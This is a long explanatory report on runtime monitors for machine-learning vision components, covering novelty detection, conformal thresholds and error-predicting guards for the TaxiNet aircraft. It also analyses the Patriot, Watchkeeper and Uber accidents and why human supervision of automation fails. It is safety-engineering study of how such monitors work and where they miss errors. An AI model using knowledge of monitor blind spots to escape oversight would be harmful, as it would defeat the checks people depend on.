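With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that checks 10 camera frames a second raises about six false alarms a minute. If every alarm stopped the aircraft, it would travel about 50 metres between stops.

Real events are also rare. Suppose that the monitor checks short windows of video, that one window in 10,000 is truly novel, and that the monitor catches 95% of those. A million windows would give:

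| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Truly novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (about 1%) are real, so an operator checking every alarm would probably stop checking carefully.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 novel windows, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 familiar windows. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold that strict needs more than 10,000 scores. The stricter threshold would also make the monitor miss more novel windows.

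The share of alarms that are real depends on where the system operates. If an enemy uses decoys and smoke so often that one window in 100 is novel, the same monitor raises 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones per million windows, so almost half are real. A monitor that is a nuisance on a home airfield could therefore be useful at the front, although it might catch a smaller share of novel windows if the enemy tries to evade it.

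### Combining evidence over several frames

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for three consecutive alarms, which adds only 0.2 seconds, but this helps little if false alarms tend to repeat. If frames were independent, familiar images would produce three in a row with a probability of 0.01³, or about once in 28 hours of taxiing. If each false alarm instead had a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, because the wet patch is still in view, a run of three would start at about 0.8% of frames (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with the 1% of frames that trigger a single false alarm.

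Koutsoukos describes a more flexible method, the martingale test, which multiplies together one factor for each frame:

factor = ε × p^(ε − 1)

ε lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a frame with p = 0.005 contributes a factor of about 7, and a frame with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.7. Three frames with p = 0.005 multiply the evidence by about 350. If the p-values of familiar frames are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1. The full method averages the product over all values of ε, so engineers don't have to choose one. Related frames can make the product grow steadily even in normal conditions, so Koutsoukos counts only the frames in a recent window.

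A cumulative-sum detector can then track this evidence over a longer period. It keeps a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + M − δ)

The monitor keeps a running total, S, that never falls below zero. For each frame, it adds M, the latest evidence that the image is unfamiliar, and subtracts a fixed amount, δ. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. In an invented example, δ is 2 and the threshold is 20. Familiar frames with M = 1 keep S at zero. In heavy rain, M = 6 raises S by 4 per frame and triggers the alarm after 6 frames, or 0.6 seconds. In drizzle, the weaker evidence of M = 3 raises S by only 1 per frame, so the alarm takes 21 frames, or 2.1 seconds.

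The aircraft can drift towards the runway's edge during the delay before the alarm. Suppose drizzle makes it veer off the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees. At 5 m/s, it drifts 1.8 metres sideways in the 2.1 seconds before the alarm. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², it travels another 12.5 metres before stopping, which takes it a further 2.2 metres sideways. It stops 4 metres from the line, inside the 6-metre limit that Sinha and colleagues used. An aircraft that was already 3 metres off the line would stop outside the limit.

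### The difference between unfamiliar and wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to reject wrong outputs, and that novelty is only a stand-in for error. The two can come apart in both directions, as these taxiing examples show:

| | Estimate is right | Estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | The aircraft is on the line on a clear morning | The network misjudges the angle on a clear morning |
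| Unfamiliar image | Snow lies on the grass but the line is clear | Heavy rain hides the line |

The researchers illustrated the problem by brightening test images in three steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. There is also no obvious step at which the images become "unfamiliar".

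They then simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 combinations of image sets and networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed object types the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse on distorted images and on images altered by an attacker. These results are old and come from small benchmark images, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But better novelty detection cannot remove the problem, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

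A novelty detector can miss a much larger share of the network's errors when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the network gets 60 of them wrong. It also gets 2% of the 9,900 familiar images wrong, which is 198 errors. A perfect novelty detector would catch the 60 errors on unfamiliar images and miss the other 198, or 77% of the total.

TaxiNet makes many errors on ordinary images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted TaxiNet's estimates for 11,108 images into broad classes. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly 96% of the time when it was pointing left of the line, but only 52% of the time when it was pointing right. The researchers suggest the camera's position may explain the difference. They treat these images as representative of normal use, so a novelty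 monitor would probably have accepted most of them.

### Monitors trained to predict errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a guard that predicts errors directly. They extracted rules that link neuron values inside TaxiNet to estimates that are wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard rejects an image when its neuron values match a rule. About 82% of the images passed. TaxiNet classified heading correctly for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and distance for 66%, compared with 62%.

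The gain is modest. The published counts imply that the guard rejected 1,983 images. It caught 1,143 of the 3,333 heading mistakes, or about a third, but also rejected 840 images whose heading class was correct. This is a rough measure because the rules target large errors in metres and degrees, not changes of class.

In the researchers' model, the system takes another picture after a failed check and aborts after ten failures in a row. If each check failed independently 18% of the time, ten failures in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. But rain on the lens would affect all ten pictures, so an abort is far more likely in bad weather. The researchers assume that the mix of images never changes, and they leave removing this assumption to future work.

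Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, include changed conditions by creating them deliberately. They start with photographs of German road signs and an existing classifier, then add haze and blur in different strengths and combinations. Five strengths of each would give 25 degraded sets of images. The formula for haze is:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

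Setting ε = 0.5 halves the brightness difference between white paint and dark asphalt. The researchers measure the classifier's accuracy on each degraded set and assign the set a safety level. For example, accuracy above 90% might mean "normal operation" and accuracy below 20% "emergency stop". A second network then learns to predict the safety level from the image alone. In use, this monitor doesn't need correct answers for comparison, and it can ignore haze that doesn't harm the classifier.

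Vardal and colleagues present their experiments as an initial demonstration. Their monitor learns only the kinds of degradation that someone thought to simulate. Each label also describes average accuracy in certain conditions, so a sign that the classifier misreads on a clear day still counts as "normal operation". Such a monitor could help the reconnaissance drone in fog, but probably not with the combine harvester.

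Sinha and colleagues still used the reconstruction score but calibrated it on failures. They counted an estimate as a fault if it was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They recorded 100 simulated runs in varied weather, with the true position available, and kept the score at the first fault in each run that had one. Using only one score per run avoids the problem of related frames. They then set the threshold low enough that most of the fault scores were above it. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance of 5%, for example, the monitor raises an alarm at any score above the fifth lowest.

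Unlike the ordinary conformal p-value, this method limits the share of faults that the monitor misses. In the example, the guaranteed limit is 5% plus 1/(99 + 1), or 6%. But the developers need at least 20 recorded faults to build a useful monitor with a 5% tolerance, and the guarantee weakens if conditions in use differ from those in calibration. It therefore covers rain that the developers have already tested but not events that nobody foresaw.

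The researchers tested the monitor on 900 more runs. The miss rate stayed within the calculated limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even at a tolerance of 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. As a fallback, the aircraft braked to a halt using only the speed measurement, and the controller planned every movement so that this would remain possible. The aircraft could not resume normal taxiing afterwards.

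### Slowing down before stopping

A DARPA-funded demonstration by Collins Aerospace relied less on judging images. It used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy website. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three conventional monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the neural network. The preferred monitor uses satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when the others are unavailable.

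If these estimates show that the aircraft is heading for the edge, the system commands it to slow down or halt. With braking of 1 m/s², slowing from 5 to 2.5 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 12.5 to about 3 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft endangers any aircraft about to land. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, but the system uses it only to help decide when the aircraft can resume after it has slowed or stopped.

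The engineers tested this design by deliberately training the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the runs that Cofer shows, but he does not report miss or false-alarm rates.

Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be simpler to verify than the network. In this case they can, because other instruments measure the same quantity. But if satellite navigation gives the position reliably, the aircraft hardly needs the network, and if an enemy jams the satellite signal, the monitors lose their preferred source. The inertial monitor can replace it only briefly, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The reconnaissance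 drone has no comparable instruments for checking its classifier's labels.

### Recent work and military imagery

A good detector score does not guarantee a safer system. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), which shares three authors with the critique of novelty detection, tested monitors for a drone that has to choose a safe place to land. Some monitors did well on individual measures but added little to the safety of the whole system.

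Later work therefore focuses more on what happens after an unusual image. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) proposes forecasting safety violations early enough for the system or a person to respond. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* uses sequences of observations to predict when a system is about to leave its operational design domain. For centreline tracking, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines statistical analysis with run-time monitoring to help meet European aviation guidelines for machine learning.

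The detectors have also become faster. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) scores unfamiliar inputs with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It runs the model about a tenth as often as earlier diffusion-based detectors and comes close to the accuracy of the best of them. Fewer runs could shorten detection time, but this result does not show how well the detector would work under real changes in weather or sensors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies monitoring to vision-based landing, where the aircraft cannot stop when an image looks wrong.

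Armed forces can't apply the TaxiNet scores to their own sensors. TaxiNet uses colour images of an airfield, whereas a vehicle's appearance in infrared changes with the heat of its engine and the time of day, and spray and glare affect a naval camera's images. A project would need to test a detector on footage from the intended sensor in many separate conditions, counting the wrong outputs it missed and its false alarms per hour, before using it as evidence in a safety case.

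## Patriot and Watchkeeper accidents and the limits of operator supervision

The accidents involving Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, and Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, show how crews coped when automation misread a situation and left them little time. Neither system used learned functions for the tasks that went wrong.

Patriot's computer classifies objects on radar and can launch missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where a wrong classification is much more likely. Hawley is well informed, having worked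 on Patriot for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, but he is not neutral, because he warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in 1992.

### The Tornado on 22 March 2003

A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up a British Tornado that had just begun its descent to base after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, reports that the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The system requested an identification signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

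The Patriot computer had applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as written. Engineers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, which left them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better. Investigators could find this fault by reading the criteria, which is one advantage of written rules.

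The Tornado should have identified itself through IFF (identification friend or foe), which automatically answers a radio signal. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the aircraft did not answer. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen knew a procedure for flying without IFF but had no reason to use it. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 could have helped only if that part of the Tornado's equipment was still working.

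The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, and the crew had little other information to judge by. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

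The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British list of contributory factors seems more useful because it also includes the procedures, and a crew that correctly follows a bad procedure will probably follow it again.

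### The F/A-18 in April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, commands apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

The radar then reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in this mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

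Keeping the launchers on standby was meant to put a human decision before each shot. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, a routine order to make a launcher ready also released the missile. In semi-automatic mode, the launcher would still have needed an operator's authorisation to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement after launch, when the board judged that enough evidence was available to do so. Hawley sees hindsight bias in this judgment and considers the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew at the time that they had engaged an F/A-18.

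### The recommended changes and their limits

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error could therefore kill someone. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft.

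The British inquiry and the US board between them recommended changes to most parts of the system:

| Problem | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Airmen could not see that their IFF had failed | A cockpit warning for every type of failure, and a test of the IFF reply after take-off |
| Mode 4 performed very poorly across the force | Find and fix the faults, and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft |
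| Air-defence systems did not share a common picture | Improve communication links and the matching of radar tracks |
| Patriot operated largely automatically | Give operators more control, with new software, displays and training |

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), past exercises had already shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified. The briefing recommended manual operation and avoiding "autonomous fire units", which here probably means batteries working without a link to headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

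After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley says there is often too little time for that against a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. But Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

The Army later added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still considered training too short, and crew members moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

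### The Watchkeeper landing accident in 2018

Watchkeeper can take off and land automatically while a crew supervises it from a ground station. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper drone, WK050, crashed into a tree after coming in to land at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. The BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the official report on the crash.

The drone touched down beyond the planned point and veered to the right. Its computer did not register the landing, so as the drone neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the approach and increased engine power, and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was at 40 feet (12 metres). It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. A school less than a mile away was holding its sports day.

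The report named the engine cut as the cause of the accident. The computer had made a mistake about the landing, but its fallback, an automatic go-around, was returning the drone to a safe height when the pilot cut the engine. Otherwise, the drone would have completed the go-around and the crew could have commanded another approach. Cutting the engine left almost no height or time for a second decision.

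The published findings don't establish what the crew believed at that moment. A drone that lands long, swerves and then accelerates could easily look out of control, and cutting the engine might seem cautious. Or the crew may have recognised the go-around but doubted that the drone could complete it. The first explanation would call for a clearer display, and the second for more practice with go-arounds. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report after a freedom of information request, but withheld some of the manufacturer's technical details as commercially sensitive.

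### Earlier Watchkeeper losses

Crew intervention also played a part in two earlier landing accidents. In 2014, the crew of WK031 worried that the laser altimeter would misread a wet runway and cause an unnecessary abort, so they selected "master override", which disabled every built-in trigger for aborting the landing. In turbulence, the computer then registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air, as FlightGlobal reported from the inquiry. This was the opposite of WK050's error, and the override had disabled protections that might have stopped the landing.

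A year later, WK006 failed twice to land at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, and its crew also selected master override. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the drone then hit the runway with its nose pointing 35 degrees down. Both crews were responding to a real or expected problem with the automatic aborts, but master override disabled all of them at once.

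The two losses in 2017 fit this pattern less well. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762* quotes the inquiry's finding that WK042 stalled because its flight computer used inaccurate airspeed data. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* attributes the loss of WK043 to a computer failure, with inadequate training as a contributing factor. Janes quotes a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticising the manufacturer and the ministry for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper works and for giving its crews a "disproportionate level of complexity".

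### Why supervision fails

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Nine missiles in 30 days, spread over about 60 units, is roughly one missile per 200 days of watch for each unit. People struggle to stay alert for much shorter periods. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had observers watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

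Reliable automation makes operators worse at supervising it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied. Supervisors of a system that rarely fails therefore have little reason to check it and little experience of what a failure looks like.

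Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, where students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded correctly to about 97% of a set of events, while those whose aid failed to announce the same events responded to only 59%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

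Hawley reports that investigators identified over-reliance on automation as a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns. That fairly describes the Army, which had told crews to trust the system. It explains less well why a Patriot crew fired on the Tornado, because that crew had no accurate instrument that contradicted the symbol. More scepticism might have delayed the shot, but the crew still would not have known what the object was.

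*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined how knowledge of AI relates to automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice attributed to a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be also affected the answers. The participants were members of the public under no threat of attack, so the results may not carry over to trained crews, but they suggest that a short introductory course could make operators too trusting.

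Skills also fade when automation does the work, some faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without the automated map. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency needs those mental skills.

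More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, it did so within months, which matters for any armed force that plans to have analysts take over when a classifier fails.

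Mode confusion occurs when an operator gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) describes a simulator study that recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots watched speed and height much more closely than the display of the autopilot's mode, and often failed to notice when the mode changed. Some looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The Patriot director had a harder task, because the relevant mode was set at batteries under his command.

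### Conditions under which supervision works

People sometimes catch automation's mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said he had reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and that ground radars had detected none. One famous success is weak evidence of how often supervision works, but Petrov had several advantages that the Patriot crews lacked, including a second source of evidence and a few minutes to consider it.

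The supervisor's task also matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when an AI system fails from detecting its errors and deciding whether to override it. To take over safely, a supervisor must be sufficiently aware of the situation, which was the difficulty in the Watchkeeper landing. To correct errors, a supervisor must be able to recognise them and intervene effectively. The most demanding aim is for people and AI to do better together than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. A supervisor is therefore most useful where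 human judgement is still stronger, such as in recognising a situation that the designers did not plan for.

A minute may be enough for a supervisor to question one track if the necessary information is already on the screen, but not if the crew has to reach headquarters through another battery's radio. There may be no time for a considered human decision against a ballistic missile. People then have to decide earlier, when they set the classification criteria, the return corridors and the conditions for using automatic mode. The US directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows for these earlier decisions.

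Independent information can change a decision much more than a second look at the same data. Suppose Patriot labels all nine missiles correctly but also labels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, that produces about four false labels, so 31% of the "missiles" are friendly aircraft. If a separate source, such as headquarters' list of flights, correctly identifies 90% of those aircraft and never identifies a missile as friendly, the share falls to about 4%. If the operator only looks again at the radar track that the computer misclassified, the share may stay at 31%. These error rates are invented, but the example shows why adding a person to approve each shot may achieve little without better communications.

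Supervisors need authority and controls that let them intervene in limited ways. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement. Watchkeeper's master override had a similar fault because it switched off every abort, even if the crew distrusted only one sensor. A better control might disable only the suspect altimeter, or order the drone to climb and circle while the crew works out what is wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The proposed reprimand of the tactical director comes close to this, although he could in principle have aborted the missile in flight.

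Practice has to include failures. Hawley wants crews to train on "tough cases" and learn from experience when to trust the system, whereas the Army's pre-war training had emphasised set drills. The experiment on varying reliability supports his view because people who saw the automation perform unevenly caught more of its failures. Simulators can provide this experience far more often than real operations. But Hawley cautions that they rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which skilled intervention matters most, and instructors can't rehearse events that nobody has imagined.

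Operators also need a manageable workload. In another part of their study, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected automation failures well when monitoring was their only task. An operator responsible for several drones loses that advantage. Having too little to do is also a problem, as General Vane's question implies, so shorter watches and some active work may help. At the other extreme, a salvo of dozens of missiles would overwhelm any crew that tried to judge each one. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation in that case, so he does not recommend abolishing Patriot's automatic mode.

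Meeting these conditions depends on the organisation as well as the operator. Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people manage complex, unpredictable work with few failures. In his view, Patriot units did not meet that standard, partly because of the Army's routine personnel practices. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single outputs in real time from studying a system over weeks and then changing it. The Army already had exercise results showing poor identification, and its staff could have acted on them outside a live engagement.

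### Finding the failures before an accident

Engineers can look for these problems during design. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the people and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where information or a command passes between them.
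3. Check each point against a general list of possible failures.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The drawing shows the person and the machine each going through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, because the machine may complete its cycle much faster. The general list has two parts. The first covers whether people use the machine's output as its designers intended, or rely on it too much, ignore it or abuse it. The second covers the machine's accuracy, persistent errors, consistency on repeated inputs, sensitivity to small changes, reporting of uncertainty, and behaviour near or just outside the edge of its design domain.

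One example is a fictional AI assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. When the controller reads the recommendation, it might keep changing, make no sense or take too long to understand. If it makes no sense, the controller may start to ignore the assistant, or may follow it without understanding why. Unusual data or small changes in the input could cause this failure. Possible remedies include a warning when the assistant nears the edge of its operational design domain, training that adjusts the controller's trust, and a check for unusual patterns in how often controllers accept the advice.

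The researchers demonstrate the method on only this one invented system and give no fixed procedure for the last step, so it is not yet known whether it finds more problems than existing safety analysis. The Patriot cases offer a rough test. The question about accuracy, which the researchers want answered separately for the expected operating environment, would probably have exposed the criteria that matched a descending Tornado. The questions about the machine's behaviour would not obviously have raised a concern in the F/A-18 case, because the batteries responded consistently and as designed to the order to make launchers ready. Those questions also apply more to the machine's output than to the operator's commands. The researchers expect others to add questions of their own. A useful one would be what each command does in every mode the system might be in, which would have shown that "ready"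 in automatic mode makes the battery fire.

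## Self-driving car failures involving human backups and automatic stops

Unlike Patriot and Watchkeeper, self-driving cars use machine learning to perceive the road and predict how other people will move. They fail on public streets, and investigators have published nearly second-by-second accounts of some of these failures, a level of detail that armed forces rarely release.

The human backup differed in each of three American cases. An Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in 2018 had a driver behind the wheel. In 2023, remote staff connected to a Cruise driverless taxi only after it had hit someone. During a power cut in 2025, Waymo driverless taxis sent remote staff more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

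### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

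| Time before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
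| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | None recorded | The driver turns the wheel |

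The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Suppose the sensors find an object 0, 0.7 and 1.4 metres from the kerb at half-second intervals. These positions give a speed of 1.4 m/s across the road, which is enough to predict that the object will enter the car's lane. If the classification changes at the third reading, the software discards the first two positions, cannot calculate a speed from the one that remains, and predicts that the object will stay where it is. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, as most do.

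The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its drivers to expect such crossings, and drivers told investigators that they routinely saw them. The car was within its operational design domain, on a mapped route and a dry road, and Uber's limits allowed driving at night. A monitor that checked only those limits would have raised no alert. But a simple monitor could have treated the changing labels as a warning, by counting the changes and slowing the car while an unidentified object was close to its lane.

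### The suppressed braking and the inattentive driver

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. So if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than they allowed, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, it could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the software did not alert the driver. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

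Under this design, the car therefore responded most mildly when it could no longer avoid a collision. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time, but a rough calculation suggests that it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph (37 km/h). This calculation assumes the faster build-up of braking that Uber later adopted and ignores any delay in the brakes.

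The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This was the manufacturer's own simulation and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

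Volvo's braking system could have served as a backup like the one in run-time assurance, because it worked separately from Uber's software. Uber had disabled it to solve an integration problem. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed their radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems so that both could run together.

With these protections removed or delayed, the car relied on its driver, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up for five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. As in the research on supervision, little in her recent experience would have led her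 to expect a failure.

Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and could have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. Uber had cameras facing the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Its evidence seems to justify putting more emphasis on Uber. The report concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber relied mainly on one person doing that monitoring for protection in an emergency.

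Uber later restored the second crew member, stopped suppressing emergency braking and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software relabeled it. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is limited evidence, because the engineers knew which event the software had to handle. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

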